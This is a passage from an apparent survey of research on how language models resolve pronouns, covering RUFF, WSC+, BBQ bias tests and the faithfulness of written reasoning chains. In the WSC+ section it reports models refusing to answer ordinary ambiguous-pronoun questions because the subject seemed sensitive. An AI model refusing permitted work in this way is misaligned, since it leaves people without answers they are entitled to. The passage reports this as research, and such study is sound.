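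*WSC+* (Zahraei and Emami, 2024) compared prompts on 100 new Winograd-style pronoun questions written by language models. In Tree of Thoughts, the model develops its answer in steps and checks each step against common sense. In Tree-of-Experts, it simulates several experts who must agree on every step. GPT-4 scored 74% with Tree of Thoughts and 71% with Tree-of-Experts, Claude 2 scored 64% and 68%, and GPT-3.5 scored 50% and 52%. With 100 questions, differences of 2 to 4 points could easily be chance. Both prompts also call for steps, so these scores don't show what the steps added.

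The kind of prompt made a larger difference when the models wrote the puzzles than when they answered them. Zahraei and Emami used Claude 2 to generate 1,200 questions with four kinds of prompt. Only 14.7% of the questions written with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting met the requirements for a Winograd schema, compared with 40% for Tree of Thoughts and 49.3% for Tree-of-Experts. A written check can catch more mistakes in writing a schema than in answering one, because a schema must meet several conditions at once. For example, changing one word must switch the antecedent, and word associations must not give away the answer.

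## Distracting sentences and pronouns with no clear referent

Concept-reversed schemas mislead a model through word associations. A pronoun question also becomes harder if the text adds a sentence about somebody else or leaves out the information needed to answer it. Written steps might help with an added sentence, since the model could write down who is who. When information is missing, the right answer is that the referent can't be determined, and a model that picks one of the people is wrong, however sensible its reasoning sounds.

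### Keeping track of the accountant

Most pronoun tests give the model a pronoun and ask whom it refers to. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) instead tell the model which pronoun a person uses and check whether it uses the same one later, an ability they call pronoun fidelity.

In one text from the RUFF dataset, the introduction reads "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." The next sentence is a distractor about another person with a different pronoun, a taxpayer who needed coffee because "their" day had started early. Up to four more distractors can follow, such as "Their sleep had been fitful." The model should then fill the blank in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns" with "her".

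RUFF contains over 5 million such texts, built from 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns (he, she, singular they, and the newer gender-neutral xe). Random guessing among the four would be right 25% of the time. Two people each filled in 600 blanks and got 99.8% right.

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 models with 11 million to 70 billion parameters. For most models, they put each of the four pronouns in the blank and chose the version the model gave the highest probability, so those models could not write steps.

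Without a distractor, the text contains only one pronoun, so a model can succeed by copying it. The best model scored 95%. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Models that predict each word from the words before it, as nearly all current chatbots do, got steadily worse as distractors were added, and Llama 2 70B scored 37% with five distractors. Models that read a text in both directions, which are poor at writing, lost accuracy with one distractor and then partly recovered. One of them, MosaicBERT, scored 87% with five distractors and has only 137 million parameters.

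The task is very easy. The introduction always comes first, so a model could answer every question correctly by reusing the first pronoun in the text.

When a model is wrong, it may have repeated the distractor's pronoun ("their") or reverted to the pronoun it prefers for that sentence without any context (perhaps "his"). Gautam and colleagues excluded cases where these are the same word. Of the remaining errors, 74% to 93% were of one kind or the other, depending on the model and the number of distractors. A random pick among the three wrong pronouns would match one of these two at most two-thirds of the time, so the lower figure is only a little above chance.

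Repeating the distractor was the more common error for most models. Among the next-word predictors, its share of errors rose to nearly 85% as distractors were added. Larger models tended to repeat the distractor, while smaller ones more often went back to their default pronoun. Going back to the default, which Gautam and colleagues call bias, isn't always a stereotype about the job, because every model preferred "he" overall.

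### Step-by-step prompts on RUFF

A chain could help here by listing the people with their pronouns, so the model would only need to look up the right one. Gautam and colleagues tested this on one model, FLAN-T5-XXL (11.3 billion parameters). They chose it because, with direct prompting, it did well and its scores varied little between prompts.

They used ten templates for the question. Five left the answer open, and five listed the four pronouns as options. Each template also included either "Let's think step by step" or a longer instruction to work out the answer in steps and make sure it was right. The model could write up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. As in Kojima and colleagues' experiments, they then used a second prompt to ask for the final answer, which could be up to 10 tokens long.

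Both instructions lowered accuracy and made it vary more across the ten templates. When the researchers read the chains, they found that the model wasn't working through the problem. The chain often just stated an answer, and the final answer sometimes differed from the one in the chain.

They therefore scored the answers in the chains as well. Without a distractor, these were almost exactly as accurate as direct answers, so any drop in the accuracy of the final answers happened after the chain was complete. With one to five distractors, the answers in the chains were already much less accurate than direct answers. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model may have made things up.

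The scoring could also have contributed, because the program looked for a single pronoun in the model's text. A helpful chain would list "her" for the accountant and "their" for the taxpayer, and so contain two. The short final answers are less prone to this problem, but they also got worse.

FLAN-T5, a single model from 2022, is a narrow basis for a conclusion about written steps and an unusual choice for testing them. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, point out that FLAN models do worse with chains than with direct prompting on general reasoning tests, even though their training included written reasoning. The loss on RUFF may therefore reflect how badly this model uses chains rather than anything about pronouns. The prompts also did not include a solved example showing the model how to list the people.

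The experiment shows that telling such a model to think step by step isn't enough to make it keep track of two people. It can't show what would happen if the chain of thought did keep track of them. Gautam's later tests of reasoning-trained models on RUFF are a better guide to that.

### Three influences on the pronoun

A model that writes "their" for the accountant may have lost the link between the accountant and "her", or it may have kept the link and copied the nearer pronoun anyway. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked inside models for the answer. They considered three influences:

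- Binding links the accountant to the pronoun in the introduction, and predicts "her".
- Recency favours the last pronoun in the text, and predicts "their".
- Stereotype favours the pronoun that the model associates with the job, and might predict "his".

For each influence, the researchers searched for a part of the model's internal state that carried it. They copied that part from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. They found all three influences in each of six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, although binding and stereotype overlapped. The link to the right pronoun was therefore present, but other influences competed with it.

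They then combined the influences to predict the behaviour of ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. If $g$, $r$ and $s$ are the pronouns favoured by binding, recency and stereotype, each possible pronoun $a$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,[a=g] + w_R(r)\,[a=r] + w_S(s)\,[a=s]$$

Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if not. The weights $w$ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. A standard conversion turns the scores into predicted probabilities. Their similarity to the real probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match.

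Trinley and colleagues describe this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of behaviour, which makes the result sound more decisive than it is. Binding alone gave a similarity of at least 0.86 for nine of the ten models, so a mediocre account can score almost as well as a good one. Comparing versions of the formula is more informative. The match usually suffered most when both recency and stereotype were left out, while leaving out binding made little difference and sometimes improved it.

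In some models, the tendency to copy the last pronoun lowers accuracy. When Trinley and colleagues switched off one of Qwen2.5 7B's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, the model's accuracy on 50 texts rose from 46% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B also improved when they switched off 21 such heads, but the other four models got worse.

These experiments compared the probabilities of pronouns and involved no chains, but they suggest that the last line of a chain could matter. If it reads "the accountant's pronoun is her", the most recent pronoun is the correct one, so recency favours the right answer. Ending the chain with the taxpayer's pronoun would favour the wrong answer.

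### Distraction in German

German gives a stronger clue than English because the noun itself usually shows the person's gender. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet "die Tierärztin", so a model can choose between "er" (he) and "sie" (she) without an introduction. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) presents a German version of RUFF, on which seven models made this choice almost perfectly when the text mentioned nobody else.

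Distractors still lowered accuracy sharply. In a typical question, "die Tierärztin" appears only a few words before the blank, yet models often filled the blank with the other person's pronoun. Between 57% and 95% of errors repeated the distractor's pronoun, whereas random errors would do so one-third of the time. German did seem to reduce bias. Accuracy was 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie", a difference that wasn't statistically significant, while English models did significantly better with "he" than with "she".

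The German models could often have worked out the answer from the grammar of the sentence, so missing information can't explain most of these errors. Mewes and colleagues didn't test whether writing out reasoning steps would prevent them.

### When "neither" is correct

Each blank in RUFF and GRUFF has one right answer. Zahraei and Emami also wanted to know what models do when a pronoun could refer to either person. Their WSC+ dataset has 3,026 questions written by language models and checked by people. The answer to each is the first candidate, the second, or neither.

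About 45% of the questions are ordinary Winograd questions. Another 18% are ambiguous, such as "David and Michael went to the concert, he bought tickets." In the remaining 37%, which the dataset labels offensive, choosing either person would imply a prejudice. In one of these, an Asian man and a Hispanic man are waiting in line when "he" cuts in front. The correct answer to every ambiguous or offensive question is "neither".

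GPT-4 scored 68.7%, while five people averaged 95.1% on a sample of 200 questions. Random guessing would score 33%, but a better baseline is to answer "neither" every time, which would score about 54.5% on the whole dataset without any understanding of the questions. GPT-4 was only about 14 points above that baseline.

The most common error by GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 was choosing a person when the answer was "neither". GPT-4 made this error too, answering that "she" was Alice when told that Emily borrowed Alice's camera "but she dropped her book". GPT-4's other errors included choosing the wrong person in ordinary questions and declining to choose when the answer was clear.

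Accuracy was nearly twice as high on the offensive questions as on the merely ambiguous ones for GPT-4 and Claude 2, and roughly four times as high for GPT-3.5. The reasoning should be the same whether the sentence concerns Jack and John or a white man and a black man, since neither version makes clear who did what. Zahraei and Emami found that the models often refused to answer because the subject was sensitive, and these refusals counted as correct. A high score on such questions can therefore reflect caution about the topic rather than recognition that the pronoun is ambiguous.

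WSC+ can't show whether chains reduce over-commitment, because its chain-of-thought prompt asks for the answer before the steps. The prompt tells the model to give the number of its choice, then a semicolon, then a reason, and ends with "Think step by step." In a published reply, the model writes "0" before beginning "Step 1". A language model writes from left to right, so steps written after the answer can't affect it. When Wei and colleagues moved the steps after the answer in their own examples, most of the benefit disappeared.

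The longer prompts, Tree of Thoughts and Tree-of-Experts, also ask for the number first, but in some published replies to WSC+ questions, the model reasons before giving a "Final Answer". In one of these questions, an American woman and an African woman are shopping when "she" drops her purse. The model wrote that "she" could be either woman and that it should make no assumptions based on nationality, but it then answered "African woman".

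### A harder test with an "ambiguous" option

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes 120 pronoun questions with longer sentences and more pronouns to resolve. "Ambiguous" is a possible answer. In a short example, John sees a deer and its fawn in the forest, and "it was beautiful" could describe the deer, the fawn or the walk.

The table compares models from 2024 and early 2025. The last three are reasoning-trained.

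| Model | Accuracy | Correct out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21.0% | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7% | 44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2% | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.3% | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.0% | 60 |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 52.5% | 63 |
| o3-mini (high) | 58.3% | 70 |

DeepSeek R1 did no better than GPT-4o. The best reasoning-trained model, o3-mini, answered eight more questions correctly than GPT-4o, a gap of 6.6 points. If the two models' results differed on a third of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. On a task of counting objects in a long list, o3-mini scored 90.0% and GPT-4o scored 6.5%. Kazemi and colleagues found that reasoning-trained models gained most on formal problems such as counting and planning, and least on common sense, humour and sarcasm.

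The table doesn't compare chains with direct answers, because general models often write steps without being asked. Kazemi and colleagues also revised each task until two Google models, one of them reasoning-trained, scored below 70%. This keeps scores down and may have removed questions on which reasoning helped. They don't give a human score for these questions or separate the ambiguous ones from the rest.

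In another part of the benchmark, a model that reasons in writing does commit too readily. The questions are about whether one event caused another, and "Ambiguous" is correct when people's opinions are split. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 44 of the 45 ambiguous questions wrong. But it was too hesitant on logic puzzles where "unknown" was correct a third of the time. It answered "unknown" to 73% of them, usually because it hadn't found a proof.

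### Do chains produce more stereotyped answers?

Shaikh and colleagues tested zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting on questions about people where the correct answer was always some version of "unknown". In one question, a Mormon man and a Hindu man talk about their families, and the model has to choose which of them has more than one wife. With direct prompting, the model chose "Not enough info". With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, it wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and Hinduism doesn't, and chose the Mormon man.

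They used three existing datasets. BBQ contains questions like this one. For CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which consist of contrasting sentences about different groups, they asked the model which sentence was "more accurate" and added "unknown" as an option. They sampled five replies per question and tried two prompt formats.

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered text-davinci-002's share of "unknown" answers by 24.1 points on CrowS-Pairs, 22.2 on StereoSet and 6.3 on BBQ. Kojima and colleagues had their best-known success with this version of GPT-3. The earlier text-davinci-001 lost 11 points on average across the three benchmarks. The later text-davinci-003, which had further training on human preferences, gained about 2 points but still lost accuracy in a third of the comparisons.

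These losses partly reflect how the datasets phrase their questions. The largest losses were on the two datasets that ask which of two sentences is more accurate, a question that encourages the model to pick one. The prompt format also mattered. On CrowS-Pairs, adding a chain of thought lowered text-davinci-001's score from 52% to 23% with one format but raised it from 21% to 24% with the other. The scores with chains were nearly the same, so most of the apparent harm depended on which direct prompt served as the baseline.

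Among three models from the same 2022 series, the effect of chain-of-thought prompting got worse with model size on two of the datasets. The table shows the change in percentage points from direct prompting to chain-of-thought prompting, with the models ordered from smallest to largest.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-babbage-001 | −6 | −4 | +15 |
| text-curie-001 | −14 | −10 | +21 |
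| text-davinci-001 | −29 | −31 | −5 |

FLAN models showed a similar change. Chains of thought raised the share of "unknown" answers by about 13 percentage points for the smallest model, which has 80 million parameters, and lowered it by about 5 points for the larger ones.

The researchers also read 150 chains that had led text-davinci-002 from an unbiased answer to a biased one. In 45% of them, the model openly based its choice on a characteristic such as gender. In the other 55%, it listed facts about the situation and then jumped to a conclusion. In 37% of all the chains, it invented details that settled the question. This sample shows what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers chose only cases where the answer had become biased.

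Adding an instruction to treat groups equally and to choose "unknown" when there wasn't enough information helped the newer model, text-davinci-003, most. With this instruction and direct prompting, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both chose "unknown" at least 96% of the time. Chain-of-thought prompting still lowered that rate by about 12 points for text-davinci-002, but by only 1 point for text-davinci-003. The correct answer to every question was "unknown", so the test can't distinguish a model that recognises missing information from one that has learned to say "unknown".

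Shaikh and colleagues also counted any choice of a person as an error, even one that went against the stereotype. Their scores therefore show that chains of thought made these models choose a person more often, but not whether those choices became more stereotyped.

### Later results with reasoning-trained models

Two studies from 2025 used BBQ to compare reasoning-trained models with ordinary ones. Both studies tested the effect of training rather than of a prompt, so neither is a strict replication.

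*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) reports that reasoning-trained models were more accurate when the text contained the answer. Their advantage shrank on ambiguous questions, particularly those about age, appearance, nationality and social class. Bias didn't fall as accuracy rose, and OpenAI's o1 was more susceptible to bias than GPT-4o.

*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports results for three pairs of models. In the table, the ordinary instruction-tuned model comes first in each pair and the model distilled from DeepSeek R1 comes second. A higher bias score is worse.

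| Model pair | Ambiguous, accuracy | Ambiguous, bias score | Unambiguous, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.9 → 84.3 | 3.4 → 6.6 | 83.6 → 86.2 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0 → 78.9 | 7.1 → 7.9 | 87.7 → 90.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.7 → 91.7 | 1.0 → 5.2 | 89.7 → 95.4 |

All three distilled models did better when the text contained the answer and worse when it didn't. This would happen if they were more likely to choose a person, since that helps on the first kind of question and hurts on the second.

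The bias scores fit the same explanation. Suppose that the score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype, a common definition for ambiguous questions. If $e$ is the percentage of wrong answers and $b$ is the bias score, the stereotyped fraction of the wrong answers is

$$\frac{e+b}{2e}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair, this gives 74% for the ordinary model and 71% for the distilled one. The corresponding figures are 68% and 69% for Llama, and 88% and 81% for the larger Qwen pair. The distilled models gave more stereotyped answers because they chose a person more often, while the slant of those choices barely changed or weakened slightly.

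Written reasoning may not be the whole cause. DeepSeek distilled these models from base versions, not from the instruction-tuned models in the comparison, so they also missed the training that may have taught the instruction-tuned models to say "unknown". The two studies' results also conflict for the distilled Llama model. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* found it more accurate than other models of similar size in all 11 BBQ categories, on both ambiguous and clear questions, but in the direct comparison with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the distilled model scored 1.1 points lower on ambiguous questions.

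## Whether the answer follows from the written steps

A correct answer doesn't show that the steps before it were sound, or that the model used them. Kojima and colleagues found faulty chains before some correct CommonsenseQA answers, and on RUFF, FLAN-T5's final pronoun sometimes differed from the one in its chain. Problems of this kind are easy to confuse. Take the sentence "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy":

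- **The chain is wrong.** "The son comes last in the sentence, so 'he' is the son" reaches the right answer by a rule that fails on the twin sentence.
- **The chain contradicts the answer.** "A heavy load is hard to lift, and the son was the load. The answer is the man."
- **The chain didn't cause the answer.** "A heavy load is hard to lift, and the son was the load. The answer is the son" reads well, but the model might have answered "the son" whatever it had written.

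A careful reader can find wrong steps and contradictions in a chain, but to find out whether the chain affected the answer, researchers have to change the chain or the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call a chain faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's answer. A faithful chain can still describe bad reasoning, for example when a model matches a pronoun to the last noun simply because it came last, and says so.

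### Reading the explanations

In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus explain their answers to pronoun questions, then marked the explanations by hand. The questions came from WinoGrande and from WinoBias and WinoGender, two sets that refer to people by occupation and test for gender bias. Each model answered 50 questions per set under four prompts, which varied in whether they included six solved examples and whether the reasoning came before or after the answer. The written reasoning could influence the answer only when it came first.

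The researchers counted a reply as self-contradictory if it fitted any of these types:

- **Type 1, correct reasoning and a wrong answer.** A guard is a fan of a writer because "he" was the best at writing romantic novels. The model explained that the guard admired the writer's novels, then answered that "he" was the guard.
- **Type 2, wrong reasoning and a correct answer.** An analyst runs into an attendant "who kept raising his voice with customers". The model argued that "his" indicates a male person and so must mean the attendant.
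- **Type 3, reasoning that contradicts itself.** A cleaner gets mad at a farmer because "she" brought lots of dirt. The model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, then inferred that "she" was the cleaner because the cleaner was the one who got mad.

The table gives accuracy and then the self-contradiction rate, the share of replies that fit any of the three types, both in percent.

| Model | Solved examples | Order | WinoBias | WinoGender | WinoGrande |
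|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | answer first | 56 / 28 | 86 / 60 | 74 / 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | reason first | 56 / 34 | 80 / 40 | 64 / 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | six | answer first | 72 / 32 | 96 / 26 | 78 / 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | six | reason first | 72 / 38 | 90 / 22 | 80 / 20 |
| Mistral 7B | none | answer first | 44 / 48 | 82 / 42 | 72 / 24 |
| Mistral 7B | none | reason first | 74 / 46 | 78 / 26 | 68 / 30 |
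| Mistral 7B | six | answer first | 36 / 50 | 84 / 26 | 74 / 26 |
| Mistral 7B | six | reason first | 46 / 44 | 94 / 32 | 66 / 30 |
| Claude 3 | none | answer first | 78 / 10 | 86 / 12 | 94 / 6 |
| Claude 3 | none | reason first | 90 / 64 | 96 / 20 | 92 / 6 |
| Claude 3 | six | answer first | 86 / 10 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 4 |
| Claude 3 | six | reason first | 86 / 8 | 98 / 6 | 98 / 4 |

A model can get most answers right even when much of its reasoning is bad. When GPT-3.5 was given no examples and asked to answer before explaining, it got 43 of 50 WinoGender questions right (86%), but 30 of its replies (60%) were self-contradictory. At least 23 of the right answers therefore came with reasoning that the researchers rejected. Claude 3, given examples, got 100% of the WinoGrande questions right, and only 4% of its replies were self-contradictory.

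Liu and colleagues describe the results for the two orders as similar, and the averages support this. Across all prompts and sets, accuracy was 78% with the answer first and 79% with the reasoning first, and the self-contradiction rates were 25% and 27%. In 14 of the 18 comparisons, the self-contradiction rate changed by 8 points or less, well within the margin of error for 50 questions.

The clearest exception is Claude 3 on WinoBias with no examples in the prompt. Putting the reasoning first raised its accuracy from 78% to 90%, but the self-contradiction rate rose from 10% to 64%. Only five answers were wrong, so at least 27 of the 45 correct answers followed reasoning that the researchers rejected.

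Order also affected the kind of fault. The appendix counts Type 1 and Type 2 replies on 200 WinoBias questions that go against gender stereotypes, apparently all answered by GPT-3.5:

| Prompt | Correct reasoning, wrong answer | Wrong reasoning, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, answer first | 7 | 60 |
| No examples, reason first | 20 | 35 |
| Six examples, answer first | 24 | 33 |
| Six examples, reason first | 44 | 30 |

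When the model reasoned first, it more often wrote acceptable reasoning and then gave the wrong answer. Without examples, answering first produced more right answers with bad explanations. The total does not show this shift, which matters to anyone who uses the chain to check the answer.

### What the self-contradiction rate measures

Many replies classed as self-contradictory don't contain a contradiction. The Type 2 argument about "his" is poor, but it does lead to the attendant. Liu and colleagues sorted the faults in another 2,126 replies from GPT-3.5 and Mistral into finer categories. The prompts for these replies included solved examples, and the models gave the answer before the steps. The table covers the two halves of WinoBias, with 353 sentences each. "Pro" sentences agree with gender stereotypes about occupations, and "anti" sentences go against them. Every row after the first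 shows shares of the self-contradictory replies.

| Category | Fault | GPT-3.5, anti | GPT-3.5, pro | Mistral, anti | Mistral, pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-contradictory replies | | 129 | 196 | 163 | 113 |
| Evidence missing | ignores part of the sentence | 8% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Incomplete reasoning | never links the evidence to the answer | 17% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| Questionable cause | relies on something irrelevant, such as the pronoun's gender | 3% | 14% | 2% | 11% |
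| Begging the question | assumes the answer | 67% | 80% | 28% | 72% |
| Wrong context knowledge | misreads the sentence | 2% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Type 3 | contradicts itself | 1% | 0% | 21% | 1% |

The most common fault in three of the four columns was begging the question, or assuming what the explanation should prove. In one example, an analyst walks to a cashier because "she needed to make a deposit". The model wrote that the analyst needed to make a deposit, so "she" was the analyst. A better explanation would be that people go to cashiers to make deposits. This is a strict standard, since plenty of people would explain such an easy sentence the way the model did.

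The rate also depends on which answer is correct. GPT-3.5 had a self-contradiction rate of 56% on the stereotypical sentences and 37% on the others. This difference could arise even if it reasoned equally well about both. If a stereotype leads the model to the right answer, a bad explanation counts as Type 2, but if the same stereotype leads to a wrong answer, the reasoning and the answer are both wrong, which doesn't count as self-contradictory.

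Solved examples changed the most common fault in the model's reasoning. In the appendix's reason-first results, questionable causes made up 83% of the Type 2 replies without examples and 20% with them, while begging the question rose from none to 70%. With examples, the model wrote about the events in the sentence instead of the pronoun's gender, but it often assumed its conclusion.

Sometimes the answer plainly contradicts the written steps. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked a model to consider each person a pronoun could refer to before choosing one. The sentence was about an analyst who loved getting a haircut because "she could sit on a comfy chair". The model wrote that "she" made sense as the analyst but not as the hairdresser. It then chose the hairdresser, giving as its reason that the analyst was the one getting the haircut.

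### Can a model spot the fault?

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to find the self-contradictory replies. Its best method was to check for each kind of wrong reasoning separately, after which a program combined its judgements with the answer key. On GPT-3.5's replies to the anti-stereotype sentences, it scored an F1 of 52.2%, compared with 66.7% for four computer science students who marked a sample of 150. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged replies that really are faulty, and recall $R$, the share of faulty replies that the checker flags:

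$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4 scored slightly below a checker that flagged every reply without reading it. Such a checker would have perfect recall and a precision of 129/353, or 36.5%, which gives an F1 of 53.5%. The same calculation for the other sets puts GPT-4's method below the flag-everything score on five of the six combinations of model and question set. The students' modest score suggests that the categories are also hard for people to apply. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can detect.

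Checking only final answers would miss many faulty chains on other tasks too. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of the chains with at least one step unfaithful to that text still reached the correct answer. In some of these, the model used outside knowledge that happened to be right, and in others it made a mistake and later corrected it.

### The answer the model already favours

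Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked how much a chain depends on the answer that the model would have given without one. They split chain-of-thought prompting into writing a chain $R$ for question $Q$, and choosing an answer $A$ given both:

$$P(A,R\mid Q)=P(R\mid Q)\,P(A\mid Q,R)$$

A model's initial preference could affect either stage. To measure it, the researchers took the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each of the $n$ options with direct prompting. They measured the strength of the preference by the normalized entropy,

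$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i$$

which is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 if it spreads it evenly. Four other language models read each chain and voted on which answer it supported. Comparing that answer with the model's final choice showed at which stage an error arose.

The table shows accuracy with direct prompting and then with chains on the commonsense sets.

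| Question set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 71.1 → 69.0 | 70.5 → 74.2 | 62.3 → 76.6 |
| Social IQa | 65.1 → 65.3 | 56.4 → 63.1 | 54.2 → 64.3 |
| PIQA | 80.4 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 75.7 | 66.6 → 71.3 |
| StrategyQA | 59.4 → 62.9 | 64.2 → 66.8 | 57.2 → 60.7 |

Most of the detailed analysis concerns Mistral on CommonsenseQA. When the model strongly preferred an answer, it wrote shorter chains with more arguments for that answer and fewer against the others. The chain usually supported the original preference, so the answer tended to stay the same whether it was right or wrong. As the model's confidence in wrong answers rose, more of its errors came from the chain, while its ability to follow the chain stayed fairly stable. The wording and completeness of the chain mattered more when the initial preference was weak.

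Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. The correlations alone don't establish bias. A model's direct answer and its chain draw on the same learned information, so they should agree when that information is enough to answer the question. A short chain may also be enough for an easy question.

The researchers also use confirmation bias to explain which datasets benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. They rank CommonsenseQA as the most vulnerable to this bias, followed by Social IQa, with PIQA and StrategyQA much less vulnerable. Mistral lost 0.8 points on PIQA and gained 0.2 on Social IQa, which contradicts their claim that its gains strictly follow this ranking. OLMo gained most on CommonsenseQA, the opposite of what the ranking predicts. They explain this by saying that OLMo and Llama had weaker initial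 preferences than Mistral. This fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

A better test gave one model a chain that another model had written. The researchers chose questions for which the chain contained enough information to settle the answer and supported a different answer from the one the reading model preferred. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which the reading model adopted the chain's answer.

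| Question set | Chain written by | Answer given by | Strong preference | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral | OLMo | 50.0 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo | Mistral | 51.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Social IQa | Mistral | OLMo | 41.7 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| Social IQa | OLMo | Mistral | 38.0 | 56.7 | 69.8 |

The chain changed many answers, but when a model had a strong preference beforehand, its answer didn't follow the chain about half the time or more. This isn't always a fault, because the measure counts following the chain as success even if the chain is wrong, and a confident model's original answer may have been right. The table shows that the same kind of chain can decide the answer to one question and have little effect on another, depending on how confident the model was beforehand.

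### Chains that state the wrong answer

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished chains and changed parts of the chains. Most of the experiments used arithmetic, but one used 150 commonsense questions about social, temporal, spatial, causal and counterfactual situations. The answers were words, such as "grateful", instead of letters or numbers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters.

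| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.09 |
| The question and the full chain | 0.82 |
| The same, with the second-to-last step corrupted | 0.83 |
| The same, with the last step deleted | 0.35 |
| The same, with the last step corrupted | 0.29 |
| Correct steps ending in a wrong stated answer | 0.10 |

In the last condition, where the steps supported the right answer but the chain stated a wrong one, the model repeated the wrong answer 76% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so 66% of the time. Corrupting the reasoning just before the stated answer had no measurable effect. When a finished chain states an answer, these small models mostly copy it, whether or not it follows from the steps.

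With the last step deleted, the other steps still raised accuracy by 26 points over the question alone. Some of that gain could come from wording, since an open question has many reasonable answers and the chain gives the model the vocabulary of the expected one. Differences in wording may also explain why the model scored only 9% without a chain on questions that are supposed to need just everyday knowledge.

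The arithmetic experiments help explain the copying:

- Qwen2.5 7B gave a wrong stated answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the chain, but only 2% of the time when it came before the question. Position therefore mattered as well as content.
- With corrupted steps and a correct stated answer, the 3-billion-parameter model was right 95% of the time. With correct steps and a wrong stated answer, it was right 40% of the time.
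- The same model also copied wrong answers that Garcia had attached to its own correct chains, in 69% of cases.
- Qwen2.5 32B copied the wrong answer only once in 100 questions. Size wasn't the only factor, since Qwen3 14B still did so 48% of the time, on a somewhat different version of the test. Garcia didn't test models larger than 7 billion parameters on the commonsense questions.

When Garcia stopped the 3-billion-parameter model at different points in its own arithmetic chains and asked for the answer, accuracy was 2% after the first step, 27% after the third and 56% after the whole chain. The model was working out the answer as it wrote. A model can therefore need to write the steps to reach an answer and still not use them when it reads a finished chain that includes the answer.

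Corrupting one step at a time to find out where the reasoning happens can give misleading results. On the commonsense questions, the last step would appear to be the important one, mainly because it contains the answer. Garcia recommends testing the question alone, recording where the chain states the answer, and corrupting every part of the chain in turn.

### Cutting a chain short

Lanham and colleagues had tested a 175-billion-parameter model on its own chains three years earlier. They cut each chain off before the first sentence and after each one, and asked for the answer each time. If the answer was the same at every point, the model had probably settled on it before writing the chain. They call this post-hoc reasoning. In a separate test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest of the chain.

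If $m(t)$ is the share of answers that match the original when the model has a fraction $t$ of the chain, the summary score is the area over that curve:

$$\text{AOC}=\int_0^1\bigl(1-m(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

A score of 0 means cutting the chain never changed the answer. The score for added mistakes works the same way, with $t$ as the position of the mistake. The table lists two sets that need everyday or elementary knowledge, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and OpenBookQA, followed by a logic set and an algebra set.

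| Question set | Accuracy, direct → chain | AOC, chain cut short | AOC, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 82 → 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| HellaSwag | 71 → 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| LogiQA | 42 → 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| AQuA | 28 → 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

On OpenBookQA, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. The copying that Garcia found can't explain the low figure, because cutting the chain short also removes the stated answer. That should make the chain look more important, yet the model usually gave the same answer. The model could answer most of these questions without help, whereas the small model in Garcia's commonsense test could answer very few.

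A chain that affects the model's answer can make it worse. Chains changed answers more often on HellaSwag than on OpenBookQA, and HellaSwag accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

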